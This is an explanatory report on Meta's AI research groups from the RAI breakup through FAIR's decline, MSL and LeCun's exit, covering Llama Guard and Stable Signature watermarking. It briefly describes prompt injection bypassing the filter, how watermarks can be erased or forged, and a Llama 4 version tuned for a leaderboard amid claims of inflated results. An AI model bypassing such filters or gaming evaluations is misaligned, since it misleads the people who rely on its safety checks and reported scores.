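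Where Meta sent the staff is harder to reconcile with its explanation. Most went to a group founded nine months earlier to build generative AI products. If Meta had wanted its fairness specialists close to the decisions they studied, it could have sent most of them to the teams that run the news feed and ads, the products that earned the money and had been the subject of RAI's best-documented work. The aim of embedding specialists in product teams explains why Meta might dissolve a central team, but the race in generative AI better explains where it sent the people. Work on the older subjects did not necessarily end, since some staff in AI infrastructure may have continued to maintain tools that every product team could use, and other staff already worked on fairness in ads.

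### Purple Llama and Llama Guard

On 7 December 2023, nineteen days after confirming the breakup, Meta released Purple Llama, a set of safety tools for developers of generative AI. *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) explains that the name comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it and a purple team does both. The first release had two main parts, CyberSec Eval and Llama Guard. CyberSec Eval tested how often language models suggest insecure code and whether they comply with requests to help with cyberattacks. Meta's initial results showed meaningful risks in both areas. Llama Guard filtered conversations with chatbots.

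Work on Llama Guard must have begun before the breakup, since nineteen days is hardly enough to label thousands of examples, train a model and write a paper. The Llama Guard paper lists its authors' affiliation as the GenAI group. It thanks Arcaute and Ahmad Al-Dahle, the GenAI group's head, as executive sponsors, so RAI's leadership had some connection with the project. Purple Llama is good evidence of what the GenAI group wanted from safety research, but weaker evidence of what RAI's former members did after joining the group.

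In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built the filter from the smallest version of Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). The small size makes it cheaper to run beside a chatbot. The filter receives a list of hazards with descriptions, the conversation, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, and the required answer format. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and if "unsafe", the numbers of the listed hazards that apply. Developers can use the probability it assigns to the first word as a score to choose how cautious the filter should be.

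The standard list has six hazards:

- violence and hate
- sexual content
- guns and illegal weapons
- regulated or controlled substances
- suicide and self-harm
- criminal planning

The filter judges prompts and replies separately because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the chatbot recommends stealing one from a zoo, which counts as criminal planning. If a user expresses an intention of self-harm, even a wholly supportive reply breaks the filter's rules unless it links to appropriate health resources.

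Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic and had one of Meta's models write replies. Meta's red team then labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and replies. The researchers used three quarters of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. During training, they sometimes removed a hazard category from the list and relabelled the examples that violated it as safe. This taught the filter to enforce only the list it is given, so a developer can drop a category or write a new one.

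They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that the filter flags. A more cautious setting catches more unsafe messages but usually flags more safe ones too, and the area summarises performance over all settings. A perfect filter scores 1, while random guessing scores roughly the share of unsafe messages in the test, which is about 0.48 for Meta's own prompts.

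| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation tool | Perspective, a tool for detecting toxic comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's own prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat, a public set of real conversations | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The large lead on Meta's own tests means little, because Llama Guard was trained on the same rules and the other tools were not. Neither of the other tools had a category for illegal weapons, for example. The results on outside data are a fairer comparison. Llama Guard roughly matched OpenAI's tool on OpenAI's dataset, and scored higher (0.872) when the researchers added a few examples of each category to its instructions. All three tools scored lower on ToxicChat because real conversations were much harder for them. The self-harm results are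 also based on little data, since the full set contained only 89 such prompts and about 22 of them would have fallen into the test portion.

These results are from 2023. Meta released Llama Guard 2 and 3 in 2024 and Llama Guard 4 in 2025, extending the filter to more hazards and languages and to images. The labelled examples used to train the first version were all in English, and Inan and colleagues did not guarantee its performance in other languages. They also warned that prompt injection could alter or bypass the filter. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page. Willison (2023), an independent software developer, was disappointed that the guide released with Purple Llama mentioned prompt injection only once and wrongly described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions.

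### What a conversation filter leaves out

Llama Guard checks one conversation at a time, whereas much of RAI's earlier work involved looking for patterns across many decisions. Suppose a chatbot advises women to ask for a salary of $110,000 and men with the same experience to ask for $120,000. Llama Guard would catch a reply that openly advocated discrimination, but it would miss these replies because each is polite, appears lawful and involves none of the six hazards. The unfairness appears only when someone compares the answers the two groups receive.

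Ad delivery is even further outside the filter's scope. A housing ad can have unobjectionable text and still reach few of the Black users in its intended audience, which is why Meta needed the Variance Reduction System. The six hazards do not include privacy breaches, and the filter cannot explain to users why a post appeared in their feed, which RAI's system cards tried to do.

A filter also needs the kind of test that RAI developed, because it may wrongly block some groups more often than others. Bakalar and colleagues had shown how to check a bullying filter for this by comparing borderline posts from different groups. Inan and colleagues break down Llama Guard's main results by type of hazard, not by group of user, so developers would have had to test separately whether the filter treated dialects or religions consistently.

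## FAIR's loss of independence, 2013 to mid-2025

FAIR started with far more freedom than RAI ever had. Zuckerberg founded it in December 2013 with Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who had helped develop deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Almost all current AI depends on this technique, but few people had mastered it at the time, and companies were competing for them. According to Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023), Zuckerberg went to NeurIPS, an academic conference on machine learning, to recruit researchers.

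### What each side got

Academics who joined FAIR could continue to choose their own problems and publish the results. A researcher who left in 2021 recalled that you could "pitch a project to your manager and just do it", whether in robotics, vision or speech. He was one of seven former Meta employees who spoke to the journalist Sharon Goldman for an account of the lab's decline (Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*). LeCun defended the same principle after leaving Meta, telling the Financial Times in January 2026 that "You don't tell a researcher what to do", as The Next Web (2026) reports.

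On the lab's fifth anniversary, in December 2018, Facebook described what it had gained in return. PyTorch, a software library for building and training neural networks, began with a handful of FAIR researchers. Facebook released it publicly in early 2017 and soon used it in its own products. A translation system based on FAIR's research improved accuracy by 11% on average and ran 2.5 times as fast as the old one. FAISS, a tool for finding similar items in very large collections, offered new possibilities for recommendation engines, which are close to the core of the advertising business. Facebook lost little by giving such tools away, since outside engineers helped improve them and new recruits already knew how to use them.

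Zuckerberg and LeCun set FAIR's general aim, and researchers and their immediate managers chose projects within it. Facebook (2019) named work towards human-level intelligence as one of the lab's founding goals. FAIR had no income of its own, and Zuckerberg could change the terms whenever he wanted something else from it, but for most of a decade he didn't. An advertising company can evidently pay for open-ended research for a long time, at least when it has plenty of money and the research helps it to recruit.

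### The reorganisations of 2018 and 2022

In January 2018, LeCun stopped managing FAIR to become chief AI scientist, and Jerome Pesenti took charge of all of Facebook's AI work. By the end of the year, FAIR belonged to a larger organisation that also did applied research and technology development. The lab now had a manager responsible for products as well as science, while LeCun had more time for research. The change seems to have done little harm to FAIR's independence. One former researcher told Goldman that the lab was at its peak in about 2019.

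The June 2022 reorganisation, which also moved RAI, went further and broke up Pesenti's organisation. The teams that worked on ads and recommendations went to product engineering, and FAIR joined Reality Labs Research, part of the headset division. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, promised in the announcement that the lab's "mission and charter will remain unchanged" (Meta (2022)). Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR with LeCun and Antoine Bordes, also took charge of a new group that reviewed AI progress across Meta.

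Meta's scientific case for the move was that smart glasses would need an AI that understands what the wearer sees and hears. Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of AI Innovation + the Future of AR/VR* calls FAIR "the ideal team" to take language models in that direction. However, Goldman describes the move as a seeming demotion and reports that many FAIR researchers left after it.

Meta moved FAIR away from the teams that ran its ad business and towards Reality Labs, which was losing billions of dollars a year. Advertising is therefore an unlikely motive. The decision fits better with Zuckerberg's enthusiasm for the metaverse, the virtual worlds after which he had renamed the company eight months earlier. The move made FAIR's fortunes depend more directly on his enthusiasms.

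### Galactica and the first Llama

In November 2022, Meta's AI researchers released an online demo of Galactica, a language model trained on data that included 48 million scientific papers. Meta said the model could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. It also produced false statements in confident scientific prose, and some offensive ones. After an outcry from scientists, Meta took down the demo on 17 November, usually counted as three days after its launch. The Conversation noted at the time that the model's code was still available.

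OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. ChatGPT also made things up, but OpenAI presented this as a known weakness, and the public loved the product. Pineau told VentureBeat (2023) that Galactica had been a research project on which people had placed "a product expectation", and that Meta had probably misjudged this. She said Galactica made things up less often than other models because of its scientific training data. She said she would change how Meta handled the release, including the lack of a guide to responsible use.

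Galactica shows a weakness in FAIR's original bargain, which is that giving researchers more freedom does not automatically make their work safer. FAIR's researchers published early and often, which usually did no harm when they were releasing papers or libraries for engineers. Galactica was riskier because anyone could ask it about medicine or history, and Meta had released it without preparing the public for its errors.

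Meta was more careful with its next language model, Llama, which FAIR staff largely built. When Meta released it on 24 February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get it. When someone asked why, LeCun replied that people had thrown "vitriol" at the team the last time it made a language model available to everyone. About a week after the release, someone posted a link to Llama's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then run it without Meta's permission.

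Llama did more for Meta's reputation than anything else FAIR had produced in years, but it did not secure the lab's position or keep its 14 authors at Meta. More than half had left within about six months. Goldman cites a September 2023 report by The Information that many left after a fight over computing resources with another Meta research team, which was working on a rival model that the company later abandoned. By May 2025, 11 of the 14 had left, according to a Business Insider count cited in *Will Meta's Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?* (Johnivan, 2025). Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus* reports that five ended up at Mistral AI, a French competitor that two of them had co-founded. Another went to Anthropic.

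### The GenAI group takes people and projects

Meta created the GenAI group, under chief product officer Chris Cox, in the same month that it released Llama. By August 2023 the group had several hundred staff, some of them transferred from FAIR. These details come from a Financial Times report, available in full as Today in the Markets' *Meta disbands protein-folding team in shift towards commercial AI*.

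That report was mainly about a team of about a dozen scientists who had built ESMFold, a language model for biology that predicts the shape of a protein from its genetic sequence. It was up to 60 times as fast as AlphaFold, the best-known system of this kind, though less accurate. In November 2022 the team published a free database of more than 600 million predicted structures. Meta dismissed the team the following spring, during layoffs that affected about 20,000 people across the company. Yaniv Shmueli, who had worked on ESMFold, said Meta wanted research that could help it as a business "rather than just some curiosity projects". Pineau replied that Meta remained committed to exploratory research at FAIR, and that projects had always moved from the lab to other parts of the company. Her answer fits the transfers to GenAI better than the dismissal of the biologists, who had no other part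 of the company to move to.

Alexander Rives, who led the protein team, was not very surprised. "Meta is not a biotechnology company," he said in *Meta axed his AI biology research team* (Goldman, 2024), and he thought a new company was the right place for the much larger models his team wanted to build. He and former colleagues founded EvolutionaryScale and raised $142 million. Nat Friedman, who joined Meta a year later to help run MSL, led the round with another investor and the firm Lux Capital. Rives's team has continued its research without Meta's funding and has since produced a free atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures, according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*.

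Google, like Meta, earns most of its money from ads. Its AI lab, DeepMind, built AlphaFold and kept the team for eight years. When DeepMind broke up the team in 2026, the system had largely done what its makers set out to do and two of them had won a Nobel Prize (Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*). Meta let its biologists go within months of their main release. Since both companies rely on ads, Meta's 2023 budget cuts probably explain the difference better than its business model does.

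FAIR also lost responsibility for Llama to the GenAI group, though accounts differ on when. Goldman credits Pineau and FAIR with Llama 2, released in July 2023, while The Pragmatic Engineer credits GenAI. Both agree that GenAI built the later versions. Some insiders blamed FAIR for the loss, telling the Financial Times that its academic culture, with too little collaboration among researchers or with the rest of the company, was partly responsible for Meta's late start in generative AI.

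In January 2024, Meta moved FAIR again. Pineau and LeCun now reported to Cox, who already oversaw GenAI, instead of to Bosworth (PYMNTS's *Meta Pivots AI Focus to Product-Level Progress in Latest Restructuring*). Zuckerberg said he was bringing FAIR and GenAI closer together to build general intelligence. In an internal note that the journalist Heath obtained, Cox told staff that the change would "elevate the importance of AI research", but he also made Llama, which by then belonged to the product organisation, the main vehicle for progress. A former FAIR leader called the reorganisation a "blow".

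FAIR kept its own head and staff, so Goldman's statement that Meta consolidated FAIR and GenAI into a single group somewhat overstates the change. But FAIR no longer had an executive above it whose job was something other than shipping products. If a FAIR researcher and a GenAI engineer wanted the same chips, Cox would now decide, and he was responsible for the success of Meta's chatbot.

### Was the lab dying?

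Pineau announced in early April 2025 that she would leave at the end of May. Days later, Meta released Llama 4. Critics accused the company of rushing the release and inflating the model's test results. Goldman's article appeared on 10 April. One former employee told her that FAIR had been "dying a slow death", and other former members agreed. They said resources had shifted towards products and FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams.

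LeCun told Goldman that "this is most definitely not the death of FAIR". In his view, a separate product group left the lab free to work on what he called advanced machine intelligence, meaning systems that understand the world, reason and plan as efficiently as animals and people. Meta said it remained strongly committed to FAIR, and that the lab's long-term goals would "ultimately allow us to build our best products". Pineau said the company still supported exploratory research and that the time was right for her personally to move on.

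Some former staff were untroubled by the change. Erik Meijer, whose team Meta had laid off in 2022, said it would be "great" if FAIR disappeared. He thought companies that want fundamental research should fund universities unconditionally. Another former researcher called the focus on products a phase that every company was going through. Google had merged its two AI research labs in 2023 and directed more of their work to its Gemini models, which suggests that competition in generative AI was reducing open-ended research at other companies too.

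In May, Meta appointed Rob Fergus to succeed Pineau. Fergus had helped found FAIR and had since worked at DeepMind, which gave some support to LeCun's talk of a new beginning. Later that month, Cox split the GenAI group into a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which took over Llama. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* reports that FAIR remained separate but that one of its teams, which worked on multimedia, moved to AGI Foundations. Meta cut no jobs in this round. About a month later, Zuckerberg placed FAIR in the new superintelligence division (Fortune (2025)).

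The available data on FAIR's decline are poor. Departures are the easiest to count. Eleven of the 14 Llama authors left, but they were among the most sought-after researchers in the world and competitors were offering very high pay, so they would have been hard to keep anywhere. Goldman also reports that at least eight top researchers had left in the year to April 2025. FAIR had around 1,000 employees by then, according to the Financial Times, so eight people are under 1% of the staff. Their loss may have affected the quality of the work much more than that, but without a list of arrivals or a figure for normal turnover, the count is weak evidence about the lab as a whole.

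FAIR's publications are some evidence that the lab was still independent, at least in 2023, when its researchers won best-paper awards at four major conferences. However, awards come months or more after the research, and some of that work must have predated the GenAI group. A steady number of papers would not prove independence either, because a researcher whose manager moves her from robotics to language models may publish just as much as before.

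Computing power would be the best measure, since it limits which experiments a lab can run. The only evidence about it is what former employees told Goldman, which Meta would neither confirm nor deny. Even an accurate figure for FAIR's share could mislead. If FAIR's computing power doubled while GenAI's grew tenfold, FAIR's share would fall sharply even though it could run twice as many experiments.

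The changes in reporting lines are better documented than any of this. When FAIR began, Zuckerberg courted researchers to join it. The lab was later placed in a general AI organisation, then a headset division, then a product organisation, and it lost control of its most successful project during these moves. This history is good evidence that FAIR lost independence, but much weaker evidence that its research got worse.

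### How much of FAIR's work concerned safety

Very little of FAIR's work concerned safety, judging by what the company chose to celebrate. Facebook's 2018 anniversary article covers seven areas, including computer memory for language tasks, translation, text classification and image recognition. None is a safety programme, and the closest the article comes is a remark that FAIR's vision research underlies tools for detecting objectionable content. Companies choose anniversary highlights to impress, so the article may omit some safety projects, but it is hard to believe that it would omit a large one.

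Cuts to FAIR are therefore not necessarily cuts to safety research. The protein team's dismissal, for instance, is evidence of Meta's limited willingness to support basic science but not of its attitude to safety. FAIR mattered to safety less directly, because researchers there could start work on a harm without first convincing a product manager.

Its research on watermarks for AI-generated images is an example. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) wanted every image from a given generator to carry an invisible mark that a platform could later read, because convincing fake images had become easy to make. Four of the five researchers were at Meta, and two of those four also had posts at a French university or research centre.

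With earlier watermarks, the program generated the picture first and marked it afterwards, so anyone with the source code could skip the second step. In the public version of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, this meant disabling a single line of code. Stable Signature builds the watermark into the generator itself, which makes it suitable for models that a company gives away.

The method applies to latent diffusion models, which first produce a compressed description of a picture and then turn it into pixels with a part called the decoder. Fernandez and colleagues change only the decoder, in two stages.

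The researchers first train two small networks together. One hides a string of bits (zeros and ones) in a photograph, and the other, the extractor, tries to read the string back. Before the extractor sees the photograph, the researchers crop, compress or otherwise alter it, so the extractor learns to read the string despite these changes. They then discard the first network and keep the extractor.

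Next they choose a fixed signature of 48 bits and retrain the decoder until its pictures contain it. The decoder rebuilds a training image, the extractor reads the result, and the training adjusts the decoder to reduce

total error = error in the signature + λ × visible change in the image

The visible change is the difference from the original decoder's output, and λ sets its weight in the retraining. A higher λ keeps pictures closer to the original but weakens the mark. The retraining uses fewer than 500 images and takes a minute on one graphics chip. The decoder learns to place the signal in textured areas such as grass, where people do not notice it, rather than in plain backgrounds.

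To check a picture, a platform runs the extractor and counts how many of the 48 bits match the signature. It cannot require all 48 to match, because editing damages some, but if it accepts too few, it will flag ordinary photographs that match by chance. Each bit extracted from an ordinary photograph has an even chance of matching, so about 24 will match on average. Fernandez and colleagues set the threshold at 41 to allow at most one false alarm per million images.

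The arithmetic is short. A photograph with at least 41 matches has at most seven mismatches. The number of ways to place up to seven mismatches among 48 positions is

C(48,0) + C(48,1) + … + C(48,7) = 87,825,941

where C(48,7), for example, is the number of ways to choose seven positions from 48. There are 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, possible strings, all equally likely. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 3.1 in 10 million. With a threshold of 40 the rate would be about 1.7 in a million, which is too high.

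If a platform received a billion genuine images a day, the watermark detector would wrongly flag about 310 of them. Fernandez and colleagues compare this with the best detector they knew of that relies on accidental traces of AI generation instead of a watermark. That detector would have to flag 10 million of those billion genuine images to catch half of the generated ones.

The calculation depends on the coin tosses being fair and independent. In the extractor's raw output, some bits favoured one value and some tended to be correlated, so the researchers added a mathematical transformation to correct this. They calculated the false-alarm rates from the formula because measuring such rare events directly would take an enormous number of images. They checked the assumption separately.

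With a stricter limit of one false alarm per billion, the test caught 99% of unedited images, 84% of images cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% of images that had been cropped, brightened and compressed. A provider can also give each user a copy of the model with a different signature, to trace a picture to the person who made it. Each extra signature raises the chance of a false match, so the threshold has to rise (to 44 for 1,000 users), and the test then misses more edited images.

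An attacker with the original, unmarked version of the generator's compression system can erase the watermark with little visible damage to the image. If the extractor leaks, an attacker can remove watermarks or forge them on real photographs. An image carries the watermark only if the generator's maker agreed to add it, so its absence does not prove that a photograph is genuine.

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a broader work on watermarks, devotes a chapter to the method, so the research continued after the 2023 paper. This was useful safety work on a practical problem, and Meta had its own reasons to want it, because it runs platforms that receive huge numbers of images and was about to make open release the centre of its AI strategy. The work did not threaten engagement or ad sales. It shows that FAIR could produce safeguards for generative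 models, but it is little evidence of whether Meta would have tolerated FAIR researchers questioning the feed.

### LeCun on catastrophic risk

FAIR's researchers published much less on frontier risk, and LeCun's views are one likely reason. He has argued for years that fears of AI wiping out humanity are misplaced, because intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In his view, people have that drive because they evolved as social animals, and a machine will have it only if someone builds it in. He also thinks it is too early to work out how to control superhuman systems when nobody knows how to build one. He points out that engineers made aircraft safe by improving real aircraft, and he expects the same of AI.

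His doubts about language models make the danger seem even more distant. He is sceptical that systems built around them will ever reach human-level intelligence, and he avoids the term "artificial general intelligence" (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, a study of whether a language model might escape its developers' control is about a system that will never be intelligent enough for the risk to matter.

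LeCun has proposed a way to make more capable machines safe. In a 2022 position paper, he described a system with a world model, which predicts the outcomes of possible actions, and a cost function, which scores each predicted outcome. The system searches for the actions with the lowest cost. Part of the cost function is fixed by design, and learning cannot change it. He later called this approach "objective-driven AI" and the fixed safety terms "guardrails".

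A household robot carrying a pan of boiling water might have a choice between a direct route that takes 20 seconds and a detour that takes 35. Each second adds one point to a plan's score, and the robot picks the plan with the lowest score. A guardrail adds 1,000 points to any plan that brings the pan within a metre of a child. If a child is sitting by the direct route, that route scores 1,020 and the detour scores 35, so the robot takes the detour. Nobody can talk it out of this with a clever request, as people regularly do with chatbots, because the guardrail is part of how it chooses rather than a behaviour it learned in training.

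The safety of such a robot still depends on how well it learns to recognise a child and predict where she will go. If it expects her to stay on the sofa and she runs across the room, the guardrail will not protect her. Writing the fixed guardrails is difficult too. A rule that protects children does not protect a dog, and a machine that is good at finding plans that score well under its rules will also be good at finding the cases its designers forgot. Researchers who worry about catastrophe, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, regard this difficulty as a central part of the problem. LeCun treats it as engineering that people can do step by step. His design also provides no safeguards for the language models that Meta was releasing, which do not choose their words in this way.

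LeCun's opinions could discourage work on frontier risk at FAIR even if he never forbade it. He helped to hire the staff and was the lab's public face, so a young researcher who feared losing control of AI had good reason to apply elsewhere, such as to DeepMind. DeepMind had people working on long-term safety by 2017, and its parent company also relied on advertising. FAIR built no comparable programme in those years, when product managers had the least control over its researchers. FAIR's neglect of frontier risk therefore began well before the lab lost its independence, and probably owes more to LeCun's scientific judgement than to Meta's need to sell ads.

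## Meta Superintelligence Labs and the research layoffs

FAIR got a new boss in 2025 because Llama 4, a model it had not been in charge of building, failed. The GenAI group released Llama 4 on 5 April, and developers were unimpressed. *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers* (Buntz, 2025) describes how quickly the model's reputation fell. An experimental version had briefly ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. This version gave unusually long answers full of emojis, and Meta confirmed that it had been customised for chat. It was not the version Meta released to developers. By late October the public Llama 4 models ranked in the 80s and 90s for general text, behind models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek.

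Meta also delayed a larger model, Behemoth, because company leaders doubted its capabilities. Zuckerberg responded by getting directly involved in Meta's AI work and recruiting researchers himself, reportedly offering some of them $100 million for a single year. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as its first chief AI officer.

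On 30 June, Zuckerberg founded MSL and put Wang in charge. In a memo that Fortune obtained, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "coming into sight". The division would contain "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" and a new lab, which became TBD Lab, to develop the next generation of models.

FAIR now belonged to a division whose first job was to catch up with OpenAI and Google. In July, Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on the original ChatGPT at OpenAI, as the division's chief scientist. LeCun remained chief scientist of FAIR, but SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's exit highlights tensions in Meta's shifting AI strategy* (2025) reports that Wang replaced Cox as his manager. Wang's main task was to build better language models, which LeCun had long doubted would lead to human-level intelligence.

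### FAIR's new task

On 19 August, Wang told staff that he was dividing MSL into four groups. Huang had already reported the plan for The Information in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*.

| Group | Head | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Train Meta's largest models |
| FAIR | Rob Fergus, with LeCun as chief scientist | Do research and supply ideas for those models |
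| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Build AI into consumer products |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | Run the computing systems that the other groups need |

(The American Bazaar names Zhao as the head of TBD Lab, but other accounts of the memo name Wang.)

Wang wrote in the memo that FAIR would become "an innovation engine for MSL", according to a report by The Verge that TechYes reproduced. Meta would aim to use many of the lab's ideas and projects in TBD Lab's larger training runs.

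Training a large model takes many chips and can last for months, so developers usually test new ideas on small models first. Suppose a FAIR researcher finds a training method that reduces a small model's arithmetic mistakes by 10%. TBD Lab might try it on a model ten times as large, and add it to the main training run if the improvement persists. The idea would then reach hundreds of millions of users, which a published paper might never do. But a colleague who studies robot hands has nothing to offer the next language model, however good her work is, and she may have trouble getting chips.

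The American Bazaar describes this as a more active role for FAIR and says that little of the lab's work had previously reached Meta's AI division. That claim is hard to reconcile with PyTorch and the first Llama. FAIR had often supplied the rest of the company with useful work before Wang made that an explicit purpose of the lab in August.

Around the same time, Meta made it harder for FAIR to publish. Two people familiar with the matter told The Information that the lab's papers would need an additional review before release. Six people said some members saw this as restricting a freedom they had previously had. Meta had also pushed FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. The change bothered LeCun so much that in September he mused to colleagues about quitting as FAIR's chief scientist. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann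 LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, Zhao's appointment was part of the reason he considered quitting.

According to heise online's *FAIR*, a Meta spokesperson replied that research was one of the main pillars of MSL and that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". This does not contradict the complaint, because a company can add a review, delay papers by weeks and discourage researchers from submitting some of them without formally refusing permission.

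The review matters for safety because outsiders learn through publication about faults that a company would prefer to keep quiet. A manager who checks papers for trade secrets could also object to an embarrassing result. It is unclear whether Meta used the review this way. Its known motive, keeping useful ideas from competitors, applies much more to a new training method than to a study of bias.

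### The cuts of 22 October 2025

Wang announced on 22 October that Meta would cut roughly 600 of the several thousand jobs in MSL. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations*, which broke the story, reports that the cuts would affect FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams. TBD Lab would lose nobody and was still hiring. Wang encouraged the people affected to apply for other jobs at Meta, and the company expected most of them to find one there.

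The figure of 600 therefore counts jobs that Meta eliminated in MSL, and fewer people may have left the company. Capoot reports in *Meta cuts 600 jobs from artificial intelligence unit* that Meta told at least some of the affected employees that their employment would end on 21 November. Until then they would be on paid notice without access to internal systems, and could use the time to look for another role. Severance was 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for every completed year of service, minus the notice period.

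MSL had just under 3,000 staff after the cuts, according to Buntz, so it had lost about a sixth of its workforce. Meta had to disclose to the state of California that at least 318 of the lost jobs were at its Menlo Park headquarters.

Meta's own list of the areas affected by the cuts, which appears in RTÉ's *Meta cutting hundreds of roles in AI unit*, includes FAIR, product and infrastructure teams. Some early reports could give the impression that all 600 jobs were in FAIR. Briefly's *Meta is reportedly downsizing its legacy AI research team*, for example, says that Meta planned to cut around 600 roles "within its legacy AI research division", although it adds that the cuts would also affect product and infrastructure teams.

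FAIR's share of the cuts does not appear to be public, and second-hand accounts disagree about it. SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs* reports, citing the New York Times, that most of the cuts were in FAIR. Telegraph.ng's *Meta to cut 600 jobs in Artificial Intelligence*, which also draws on American press reports, says they fell mainly on product and infrastructure teams.

The Financial Times had put FAIR's staff at around 1,000. If Meta had spread the cuts evenly across the division, FAIR would have lost about 170 people, or 17%. If more than half of the cuts were in FAIR, it lost over 300 people, or more than 30%. A lab could recover from the smaller loss within a year or two of normal hiring, but the larger one would probably end whole lines of research.

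### Why Meta made the cuts

Wang's stated reason was speed. He wrote that people on a smaller team would need "fewer conversations" to reach a decision, and that each person would have more scope and impact. The number of pairs of people who might need to consult each other falls from 45 in a team of ten to ten in a team of five. Meta's leaders had concluded that the older AI groups had become too bureaucratic. Zuckerberg had said earlier in the summer that the best team was the smallest one whose members could hold a whole project in their heads.

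Saving money on salaries is a less convincing explanation. SiliconANGLE's *Meta lays off 600 AI workers to streamline its Superintelligence Labs unit* (2025) estimates the savings at several million dollars, which is surely too low for 600 people in this industry. Even if each had cost Meta $1 million a year, the layoffs would have saved $600 million a year, about half a per cent of the roughly $116 billion it expected to spend in 2025. Paying for the stake in Scale AI would have taken almost 24 years of such savings. The day before Wang's memo, Meta announced a $27 billion deal to finance a data centre in Louisiana.

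Freeing up chips may have been a better reason for the layoffs than saving on salaries. A person inside Meta told CNBC that the AI unit was considered bloated, and that FAIR and the product teams were competing for computing resources. AI researchers' experiments can cost more than their pay. If Meta wanted to give TBD Lab more chips, it would help to have fewer researchers elsewhere who also wanted them.

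Meta exempted TBD Lab from the cuts, which suggests that it also had more confidence in its new recruits than in its existing staff. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) notes that the lab included many of the highly paid people who had recently joined. The company clearly did not want fewer AI researchers overall. Holger Mueller of the analyst firm Constellation Research told SiliconANGLE that such cuts often happen when new leaders arrive and want to do things differently. Protecting advertising income does little to explain these choices, since nobody has suggested that the people Meta dismissed threatened that income.

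### Who lost their jobs

A few of those affected identified themselves on social media. The best known was Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR who had led work on a program that plays Go and later studied reasoning in language models. Another, Jiaxun Cui, was a recent PhD graduate who had joined Meta only months earlier to work on reinforcement learning. *Meta layoffs follow-up*, an account of their posts on the Chinese financial site Longport, reports that Tian apologised for recommending Cui for the job. He said that Cui had ended up in "endless departmental restructuring" and had done no research on reinforcement learning. This is one person's experience, but it shows how four restructurings in six months could waste new hires' time.

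Zhiwen Jiang had started on 18 August and worked on post-training and evaluations for Meta's AI assistant. In post-training, developers teach a model behaviours such as following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. Evaluations measure how well the trained model works. Jiang's job could therefore have involved safety, but most post-training aims to make models more useful, and Jiang gave no details in a short post.

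These people are a poor sample of the 600. Researchers looking for a new job have a reason to announce it, and the press covers well-known ones. An engineer who maintained a safety filter and quietly transferred to Instagram would not show up in such reports.

### LeCun's exit and AMI Labs

On 11 November 2025, three weeks after the cuts, the Financial Times reported that LeCun planned to leave. He confirmed this in a memo to staff on 19 November, saying he would leave at the end of the year to start a company. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) adds that Meta planned to partner with the new company, which suggests the two sides parted on tolerable terms.

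LeCun has since given a scientific reason for leaving: he argues that Meta and its competitors will reach a dead end because they rely entirely on language models. He wants to build systems around the world models he proposed in 2022, which would learn from video and spatial data. He has said that such systems may take about a decade to mature (Fortune, 2025). A manager who has to catch up with OpenAI within a year or two has little use for such a programme, even if he fully agrees with it. LeCun's later complaint about people who tell researchers what to do suggests that he also objected to the new management. He had considered resigning before the layoffs.

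LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), started in Paris in December 2025. He is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who also leads the medical software company Nabla, is chief executive. In March 2026, AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion from investors including Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia and Samsung. It does not expect to have a product to sell for around five years.

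Other funders were evidently willing to pay for this research after Meta lost interest in it. The protein scientists Meta dismissed in 2023 also found other funders, on a smaller scale. Meta could also have afforded to keep LeCun's programme. Spread over five years, AMI Labs' funding comes to about $206 million a year, less than 0.4% of what Meta spent on research and development in 2025.

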